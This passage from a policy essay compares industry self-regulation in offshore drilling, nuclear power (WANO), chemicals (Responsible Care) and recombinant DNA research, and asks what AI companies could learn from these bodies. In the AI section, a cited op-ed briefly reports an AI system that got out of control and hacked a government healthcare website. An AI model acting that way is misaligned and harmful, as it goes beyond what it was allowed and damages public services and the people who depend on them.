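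Insurance put only weak pressure on offshore operators to be safe, however. A 1990 law made them pay clean-up costs but capped their liability for other damages at $75 million, unless they had been grossly negligent or had breached regulations. BP's spill cost tens of billions of dollars, and no company had to show that it could pay anything close to that. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but small producers said they could not afford the premiums, and no change had passed by the end of 2010. Insurers charged more after the spill, by up to half for deepwater rigs according to early reports. But a general increase penalizes careful and careless operators alike, whereas the nuclear insurer NEIL charged less for plants with good INPO grades.

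The commission also insisted that an institute should supplement the regulator and never replace it. One of its cautionary examples was the electric utility industry, which had created INPO. Utilities that opposed regulation of toxic ash from coal plants followed a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

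### The Center for Offshore Safety

By 2012 the offshore industry had its safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety (COS), which was part of API. COS first concentrated on companies drilling in deep water and later invited all offshore operators and contractors to take part, according to Offshore's *Achieving Sustainable Safety Objectives with SEMS* (2014). Its first project was a programme of independent audits. It worked with other industry groups on guidance for the audits and on checklists, a tool that INPO had deliberately avoided.

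COS also left out the peer evaluators. To earn its certificate, a company must run a SEMS that meets API's recommended practice, be audited by a COS-accredited firm, and make any necessary corrections, as API (2023) explained when it offered the certificates to offshore wind companies. This third-party certification probably eases the worry about trade secrets, because the auditor does not work for a competitor. But engineers from one company don't spend two weeks watching how another works, so they take fewer lessons home.

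The audits get much of their force from the government. The Interior Department finally made a SEMS compulsory after the blowout. Its offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), later required auditors to be accredited by a body it had approved, according to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*. That rule took effect in June 2015, and COS was the first body BSEE approved and, at the time, the only one. Operators must have an audit at least every three years and send the report to BSEE, which holds them responsible for fixing any problems found, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*.

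An offshore operator that ignores bad findings has to answer to the federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). At the Center for Offshore Safety (COS), it mainly risks losing its certificate, which the law does not require. COS has no obvious equivalent of INPO's closed session for chief executives, or of NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer.

Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, whereas COS represented about 75 per cent of the offshore industry in 2022, measured by hours worked. COS had changed its membership terms the year before to reach more companies (World Oil, 2022). Far fewer companies have a COS certificate. HWCG, a consortium that helps companies contain blown-out wells, said when it received its own that COS had issued only 45 since 2013, to 24 companies. Many operators seem to do the audit that the regulator demands without seeking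 the voluntary certificate. These figures don't measure whether wells became safer.

The commission had proposed an independent institute with its own inspectors, but the industry built an accreditation service inside its trade association, API. The change made sense for the companies because API already existed, its members trusted it, and outside auditors posed less of a threat to their secrets than rivals would have. However, the arrangement left the regulator to do most of the enforcing.

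### Reactors abroad

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) stayed much closer to INPO's model. Operators formed it in 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. It gained enough trust to organize reviews at every nuclear power plant in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety*. Teams of experts from other members' plants carry out the reviews. WANO has its head office in London and regional offices in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Gallier reports that INPO and the Atlanta office work with plants as far away as Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

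Peer review therefore spread to other countries, but the means of enforcing it did not. No world regulator can shut a reactor, and no global equivalent of NEIL expects every operator to belong to WANO. An operator's reasons to act on a bad review depend largely on its own government, and some governments supervise reactors more strictly than others. WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, acknowledged this dependence in a 2011 presentation at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where he called for a credible regulator complemented by a strong WANO. He also warned of complacency among some operators.

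Even the private pressure that INPO puts on its members seems to have been weaker at WANO. In *Post Fukushima WANO*, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, listed "an assessment or grading process" among the changes the organization was making after 2011. Without a common grade, it is hard to confront a chief executive with how his plant compares with others.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO". It conceded gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, on-site fuel storage and, to some extent, plant design, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Its defence is partly reasonable, because reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing what nobody had asked them to examine. But WANO was founded in response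 to Chernobyl, and more than twenty years later it still concentrated on preventing accidents and paid too little attention to how operators should respond to one. INPO's inspections had a similar gap at Davis-Besse.

Fukushima also shows the limits of shared fate as a motive. In 2012, Felgate counted 48 Japanese reactors out of operation. Most belonged to companies other than Tepco, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, so those companies paid heavily for an accident at a competitor's plant. They had as much reason to police Tepco as American utilities had to police one another, but that did not prevent the accident. They may not have seen the danger, or they may have had no way to make Tepco act. Besides a common interest in avoiding accidents, an industry needs someone who looks for the right faults and can insist on repairs.

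At a meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011, WANO's members voted unanimously for reforms drawn up by a commission of 14 chief executives and other senior managers. WANO would review emergency plans and preparations for severe accidents as well as everyday operation. It would also review every member's head office within six years, which fits INPO's experience with corporate management at Peach Bottom. WANO also agreed to assess its own offices, because the quality of their work varied.

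Each plant would now have a peer review every four years, still half as often as INPO's visits. Every team would include international experts, according to Régaldo's *WANO actions to reinforce the Operators Safety Culture worldwide* (2013). The longer interval between reviews matters less now that WANO collects about 60 performance measures each quarter from more than 400 reactors. These include early signs of trouble, such as a growing maintenance backlog, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

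There is less evidence of penalties. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) carried a report that sanctions would apply to members that did not comply, but World Nuclear News did not mention any in its longer account of the same vote. WANO later announced that it had completed the 12 projects it identified in 2011. The list in World Nuclear News' *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements* includes more frequent reviews, corporate reviews and an assessment, but no project on sanctions. Penalties may have been part of another project, but if so, WANO did not publicize them.

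WANO can therefore learn much more about its members than it could in 2010, but it has gained little power to punish them. It may have achieved universal membership partly because members risk so little by joining. Chinese and Russian operators would probably have been harder to recruit if WANO could close their plants.

### Proposals for AI

Each of these bodies was set up after a disaster, but some writers on AI hope that companies will build something like INPO before one happens.

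In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article in Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj says the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". He thinks government regulation remains essential but asks whether the companies can act first, before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He points to an AI system that got out of control and hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid or cause misdiagnoses across a health system. He thinks the nuclear industry provides a blueprint for self-regulation.

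The phrase recalls Rees's account of INPO, but Bhardwaj uses it for two problems. One, which the utilities also had, is that a single company's accident damages everyone's reputation. The other is a race. If one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, he writes, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission to do the same.

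A company that fears for its reputation wants to restrain a reckless rival, but one that fears falling behind is tempted to copy it. INPO had to deal with only the first problem, because its founders seldom competed for customers, so it is a precedent for only half of what Bhardwaj describes. It also had a government regulator behind it from the start, since the NRC was already licensing every reactor when the utilities founded INPO. Under Bhardwaj's timing, AI companies would act before governments did, and would have no such backstop until governments acted.

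Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, make a more modest case. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, regulatory documents, case histories and expert assessments. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role by applying AI companies' expertise and resources to emerging risks. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators. By consortia they mean the Frontier Model Forum and a group that the US government's AI Safety Institute had convened.

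Simpson and colleagues would copy the consortium itself from the nuclear industry and keep a role for government beside it. But neither of the two AI consortia had anything like the NRC or NEIL behind it to threaten a member's licence or insurance. Simpson and colleagues also want to reduce risks without placing excessive burdens on firms. That aim is sensible, but INPO's inspections were a considerable burden, and a lighter scheme might not have found as many problems.

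Other researchers have drawn on parts of the nuclear system outside INPO. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes work that treats the NRC's structure and powers as a possible model for an AI regulator. Other work draws on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits what it owes and requires insurance or a government indemnity. RAND studied compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries for lessons on security at AI laboratories. It found that federal agencies and industry consortia set up those regimes because they believed market forces would not produce adequate safeguards, and that the regimes used rewards and penalties to change firms' incentives for security.

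The fullest proposal to copy INPO is in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which stresses the link between INPO's inspections and NEIL's premiums. It also treats the power to revoke a licence as an important last resort when peer pressure fails, and reports an argument that utilities keep regulating themselves only because stricter regulation remains a threat. On that view, a government that leaves safety to an industry body must remain willing to take the work back.

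COS is probably a better guide than INPO to how the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning will fare. Oil companies, like AI companies, compete with one another, guard their technology and keep changing it. The oil companies did not let rivals inspect them, and COS's audits became compulsory only when a regulator required them. The AI companies' plan has no regulator to require audits.

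## The case that promises without penalties fail: Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry put its trade associations in charge of safety more than twenty years before the oil industry did. Researchers have found the results of its program, Responsible Care, easier to study than INPO's, because most American chemical companies did not join and the government has collected figures on toxic releases from both members and non-members since 1987.

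### Bhopal and the Canadian beginning

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal. The accident hurt Union Carbide financially, and according to Lenox, the shares of other chemical companies also fell, although they had no connection with the plant.

Responsible Care began in Canada five years before Bhopal, though people usually describe it as the industry's response to that disaster. In *Responsible Care*, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) trace the program to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. A dozen companies signed it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold the companies to it after an accident.

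The larger companies already knew that their reputations depended on their competitors. In the early 1980s Dow Canada polled people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the whole chemical industry. Running its own plants well therefore did little for Dow's reputation with most Canadians.

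Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust led the Canadian association to settle the argument in 1984 by making commitment to the statement a condition of membership. The association also hoped to prevent new laws, since the government was reviewing its controls on toxic substances and Canadian executives had seen regulations multiply in the United States.

Company experts then turned the statement into six codes covering chemicals from the laboratory to disposal. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed an average of six or seven drafts of each code. The finished codes contained 152 requirements, which new members had three years to meet.

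The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), ratified its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output by volume. As in Canada, companies had to accept Responsible Care to remain members.

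### What American members promised

American members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organize, but not the results they had to achieve. One code called for continuing reductions in waste and pollution but set no minimum. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

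Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant saw the individual results, which he combined into a total for the whole membership. A chief executive could therefore attend the association's meetings without his peers knowing how far behind his company was.

The association set no deadline for full compliance until 1996, when its board chose the end of 1999. That year it also began giving the names of lagging companies to a board committee, whose members and staff urged the companies to do more. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the ACC said it had expelled none.

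From the mid-1990s, members could choose to have a visit from a verification team of industry managers and a few outsiders. The team checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half of the members had had a visit.

Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign organization, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 facilities to ask nine questions about those policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

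Chemical distributors ran a stricter scheme. Their association adopted a code in 1991, suspended several companies that missed the first deadline, and in 1995 expelled three that refused to send their policies to an outside checker. It later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. Nash explains that distributors accepted this for commercial reasons. Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check on their distributors, and a distributor with ten suppliers preferred one common audit to ten separate ones. A distributor with poor practices could also lose a supplier.

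American trade associations could evidently expel members without collapsing, and antitrust law did not stop them. But in the early 1990s, chemical manufacturers had no supplier or customer that had the power to demand the same of them and wanted to use it.

### Pollution at members' plants

In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these companies were large and owned about a third of the plants.

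King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They took the weights from the law on accidental spills, which sets a threshold of one pound for the most dangerous substances and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol. Each pound of a chemical counts as one divided by that chemical's threshold, so ten pounds of a substance with a one-pound threshold score 10, while 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol score 2.

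They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release in a year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. Without this adjustment, a producer of industrial gases would look better than a maker of artificial fibres simply because its branch of the industry is cleaner.

Toxicity weights are rough. The spill thresholds correlated only moderately (0.43) with another set of weights the government was developing. King and Lenox got the same findings with a third set, so their choice of weights probably doesn't explain the results. But companies supply the figures themselves, and weighting cannot correct a false report. It also ignores how many people live downwind.

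#### Who belonged

Responsible Care's members in 1990 tended to be large, well-known companies. They also released more pollution than expected for their size and sector, and were more likely to be in the dirtier sectors. King and Lenox had predicted both patterns, because well-known companies and dirty ones have the most to gain from improving the industry's reputation. In a 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes, Lenox and Jennifer Nash linked programmes' tendency to attract dirty companies to a lack of expulsions.

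However, most of these companies had never chosen Responsible Care. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that 89 per cent of the records for members' plants came from companies that already belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989. They had presumably joined for its lobbying and other services, and the association later made the programme a condition of membership. Adverse selection better explains the companies that joined after 1990. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, although King and Lenox saw no rush of polluters to join.

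#### Whether they improved

Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, measured against what their size and branch would predict, and the difference was statistically significant. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between companies. In this second test, the effect of membership can be estimated only from the few companies that joined or left during those years. The difference kept the same sign but was no longer significant. The safest reading is that members did no better than other companies and may have done worse.

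Another of their tests compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while that of members, which had promised to reduce pollution, rose by less than 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade.

Other explanations are more charitable. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it, in which case it did some unexpected good among non-members. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start than they were.

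Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found two weaknesses in this study. Too few plants had changed status for the second test to be precise, and King and Lenox had estimated changes in plant size partly from a figure in the federal register that companies often misunderstood. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

The greater difficulty is that members differed from non-members to begin with. Researchers can compare each member's plant with a non-member's plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and in a similar neighbourhood, but they can match plants only on recorded characteristics. If companies joined because they knew their equipment was old and hard to clean up, the matched plants would still differ, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effects of the old equipment to Responsible Care.

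Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. Suppose that local politicians force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for Dow, because it has to do some of the promised work anyway. Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, which faces no such pressure. If plants in the Louisiana plant's position turn out cleaner or dirtier than similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

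The method fails if, for example, Dow learns something at a plant in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to clean up one in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that such effects were small. Their statistical checks did not contradict this assumption but could not prove it. They also lacked figures for each plant's output, so they used its number of employees instead.

An earlier draft of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In a few versions of the calculation, members' plants polluted 7 to 9 per cent more.

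The final version, published in 2013, reported a worse result. Across 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, toxicity-weighted pollution was an estimated 15.9 per cent higher at members' plants than at comparable ones. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would offset about four years of that decline.

The exact figure of 15.9 per cent deserves little weight because the estimate changed so much between versions. The direction of the effect is more certain, because neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox. None of these studies could establish why pollution might have increased. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

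### Accidents

Most releases in the federal register are routine, however, whereas Bhopal was an accident. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on 2,963 plants over the same years to examine whether members had fewer accidents. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

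Members had more of these accidents than other companies, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.12. But their plants were also larger. After adjusting for such differences and for companies' reasons for joining, the economists estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. These figures come from their presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

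This is the best statistical evidence in the programme's favour, but it is fragile. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so a programme with no effect could produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. It also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other companies.

A second estimate is harder to believe. It covers only the 212 accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of safety standards related to the codes. It implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had 6.70 such accidents a year per 100 plants. The first estimate was only 4.31 for accidents of all kinds, which include these, so at least one of the two estimates must be far off.

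It still makes sense that a voluntary programme might prevent accidents while failing to cut pollution. An accident destroys the company's own property, a loss of about $26 million in the figure Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety. Reducing routine pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the listed chemicals. Nuclear utilities had a similar motive to follow INPO's advice, because an unplanned shutdown cost them money.

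The early benefit does not seem to have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme had helped only its early adopters, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### The case for the defence

Supporters of Responsible Care hoped that chief executives would put pressure on one another, that strong companies would teach weak ones, and that neighbours would ask awkward questions. They did not expect the programme to work through penalties.

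The best account of the pressure among executives comes from Canada, where chief executives met every three months in regional groups to compare progress. Brian Wastle, who ran the programme for the Canadian association, said that the prospect of admitting failure in front of peers was so unpleasant that only one member had ever withdrawn without meeting the minimum standards. This sounds very like INPO's closed session. But inspectors set INPO's grades, whereas American chemical executives reported on themselves and could largely avoid embarrassment by not disclosing their failures.

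If peer pressure had worked in the United States, it should have affected the dirtiest companies most. Those companies did improve faster than clean ones, but membership in Responsible Care did not add to the improvement, and King and Lenox point out that it may only be a return to normal after an unusually bad year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found slightly more encouraging signs at dirtier plants. Yet they could identify a significant reduction in only 77 of their annual records for members' plants, and a significant increase in 2,459.

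Averages may hide companies that took the programme seriously. Nash describes interviews that researchers carried out at 16 medium-sized member companies in 1995. Some managers called Responsible Care a whole new way of thinking, but at other companies it changed little beyond the paperwork. In a survey by the American association that year, 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was, which suggests that the programme had changed little at many companies.

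The argument that companies learned from each other is harder to reject. Moffet and colleagues report that large Canadian companies helped smaller ones install pollution controls, despite some unease about helping competitors. If such knowledge also reached companies outside the programme, a comparison between members and non-members would miss part of the benefit. The acceleration among American non-members after 1990 is consistent with that. However, members met regularly to exchange advice, so they should have gained more than outsiders. The American data show no sign that they did.

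Companies' relations with distributors and neighbours did change in ways that toxic-release data cannot measure. All 16 companies interviewed had begun to demand more of their distributors, and nearly all had involved more employees in dealing with the local community. In Canada, many companies set up community panels, and some residents who joined inspection teams came away impressed. But in a 1999 survey for the Canadian association, the public still rated the industry no better than fair at limiting risks to health and the environment, so the programme had not restored the trust it was supposed to.

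#### Canada's outside checks

Canada also had stronger rules than the United States. In 1994 its association introduced a review of each company by a team of industry experts, a representative of the national panel and a local resident. The team interviewed neighbours, customers and suppliers as well as staff. A later rule required another review every three years. The association once asked a company to leave for neglecting its duties to the public.

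Canadian law gave members another reason to stay. A company accused of an environmental offence can defend itself by proving that it took proper care, and courts judge this partly by what other companies in the industry do. Moffet and colleagues argue that a company that had resigned to escape Responsible Care would have found its resignation hard to explain to a judge.

Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Their emissions of known carcinogens fell by 72 per cent. Moffet and colleagues credit the programme with extending the reductions beyond a few leaders to all members, and government officials and environmental advocates they interviewed agreed.

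The figures alone do not establish this. The association's members made more than 90 per cent of Canada's chemicals, so there were few non-members to compare them with. Meanwhile, the government had ordered companies to report their releases, run its own voluntary programme and legislated against some substances. The American industry also cut its toxic releases by nearly half over a similar period, but Responsible Care members there did no better than other companies.

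The Canadian review teams examined whether a company had a sound system for managing its plants, but they did not measure its pollution, so the reviews were not full audits either. In 1995, a court gave one member, Tioxide, the largest penalty yet imposed under federal environmental law. The association treated an offence as a "red flag" but did not automatically remove a company's certificate, partly because it would lose all influence over a company it expelled.

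Critics had a more serious complaint about the association's lobbying of the government. While running Responsible Care, it used the programme's good name to argue against stronger powers for regulators. The oil industry later created the same conflict of interest when it put the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

#### Gunningham's proposal

Neil Gunningham, a legal scholar who assessed Responsible Care in 1995, argued for combining the industry's own rules with oversight by government and the public. Each would supply something the others lack. Companies know their own processes best, but they have reasons to go easy on one another. A regulator can punish a company even if it resigns from the scheme. Neighbours and campaigners, unlike a trade association, can complain about a company without risking the loss of its membership dues.

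The American evidence supports him on one point in particular. Researchers could show that members were polluting as much as their competitors only because the government compelled both to report their releases. King and Lenox drew a similar conclusion from their results, proposing that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or campaigners with access to good data. They noted that INPO had such an outsider in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

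Canada came closer to this combination than the United States did, because its panel included outsiders and its government might legislate. But Moffet and colleagues report that environmental and labour critics worried that officials who sign agreements with an industry association might become reluctant to regulate it. The combination therefore depends on the government remaining willing to act against the companies it cooperates with.

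### Compulsory certification and its results

In June 2002 the ACC decided that every member would need third-party certification. Independent auditors would visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. They have had to renew their certificates every three years since. The ACC also required members to publish environmental information, including on the ACC's website.

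King and Lenox's critical study, published two years earlier, may have helped to bring this about. But the idea predated their study, which mentions a move towards outside verification and quotes industry leaders who had admitted in 1998 that the results were disappointing.

Chemical manufacturers also faced commercial pressure from their customers, of the kind they had been applying to their distributors. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The ACC tried to persuade the car makers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit.

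Companies also came to gain little reputation from belonging to the programme, because the law now covered most of its activities. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

Not all members were ready to show their results. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (October 2002), a communications manager at the paper and chemicals company Georgia-Pacific said the company believed in the programme's goals, but the manager could not give specifics about how it was complying.

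The new certificate did not guarantee low pollution, because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting goals and measuring progress, and companies still chose their own goals. The reform made such a system harder to fake but did much less to raise the penalty for polluting, and the ACC still had no record of expelling any member.

Vidovic and colleagues tested the reform by comparing members with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, before and after the 2005 change. In preliminary results, members' emissions fell relative to non-members' once certification began. However, members still polluted more than non-members throughout, and their emissions did not start falling faster in 2005. The relative fall may therefore reflect a trend that began before certification.

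The result may also make the programme look better than it was, because Vidovic and colleagues counted only companies that had obtained a certificate as members. A company that resigned to avoid the auditors would therefore not count against the programme. Even so, the result is more favourable than anything researchers had found about pollution in the programme's first decade, and it fits the view that companies behave better when an outsider inspects their plants.

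Li and colleagues compared 1,460 plants over the same period and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents, whether they counted all accidents, only fatal ones or only those related to the codes. They think companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents, so an auditor added little. If they are right, outside checks matter most for promises that cost a company money and bring it nothing in return.

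Responsible Care is still running. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits. The ACC reports that since 2017 members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent and greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14 per cent. Because these figures cover only members, we cannot use them to separate the programme's effect from that of changes in law and technology that affected the whole industry.

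## The case for researchers stopping by agreement: the recombinant DNA moratorium

Chemical companies promised to continue their work more carefully, whereas eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world in July 1974 to stop certain experiments altogether, including kinds that members of the group had themselves done or planned. The request had no legal force, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US government's bioethics commission, knew of no violation during the seven months the halt lasted.

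### What biologists feared

Recombinant DNA became easy to make in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to use restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972, researchers in California found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will fit together. A biologist could join a toad's gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium would then copy the toad's gene every time it divided.

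Researchers usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists worried that a harmless strain might acquire antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes from a tumour-causing virus, and then spread from laboratory workers to the public. Many of the researchers were biochemists who treated microbes much like chemical reagents, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

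The worry began with a student's project. In December 1970, Janet Mertz began studying the monkey virus SV40 in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford (Yi, 2025). She proposed to put DNA from the virus into bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and in June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

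Nobody knew whether the danger was real. SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, and the available information on several million people who received it showed no change in cancer rates. In The Spectator (1973), Ed Ziff, a researcher in Cambridge, England, called the risks of the new technique hypothetical but wanted full precautions until somebody had tested them.

### From a conference vote to a halt

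In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a scientific meeting in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Ziff and a colleague asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. After about half an hour of discussion on the last morning, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem.

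In an early draft of their letter to the Academy, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the milder final version, they mentioned possible benefits to knowledge and health and stated only that some of the molecules might prove hazardous. They did not ask anyone to stop work in either version.

The Academy asked Berg for help. By then, other laboratories were requesting plasmids from Stanford, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. "I was really shocked," Berg told the magazine. He and six other scientists met for a day in April 1974. Berg later recalled Norton Zinder saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

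They did so in a letter to the journal *Science*, which other biologists also signed. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those strains lacked. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
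- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA, that can copy itself.

The Berg group asked for caution, but not a halt, in joining animal DNA to plasmids, so researchers could continue much of the new work. The group also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next year. It admitted its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

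Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama responded with a 16-page memorandum. He promised to stop the Type 1 experiments he already had under way and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in plasmids, was angry, partly because the version in *Nature* had dropped a word and so appeared to ban his long-standing research.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, 90 of them American, received invitations to the conference at Asilomar, which opened on 24 February 1975. Sixteen reporters also came, having agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms.

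James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted without the categorical restrictions that one working group proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Her question was fair, since nobody had measured the hazards in the meantime. But under the Berg letter, the moratorium could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and Asilomar relied mainly on the second.

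Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for what he called biological containment, in which researchers would use bacteria and plasmids weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. By combining this with physical barriers, the conference could estimate each experiment's risk and require a matching level of containment, instead of having to decide whether the experiment was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

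| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept lower than outside, weakened bacteria |
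| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The conference still ruled out a few experiments, namely cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

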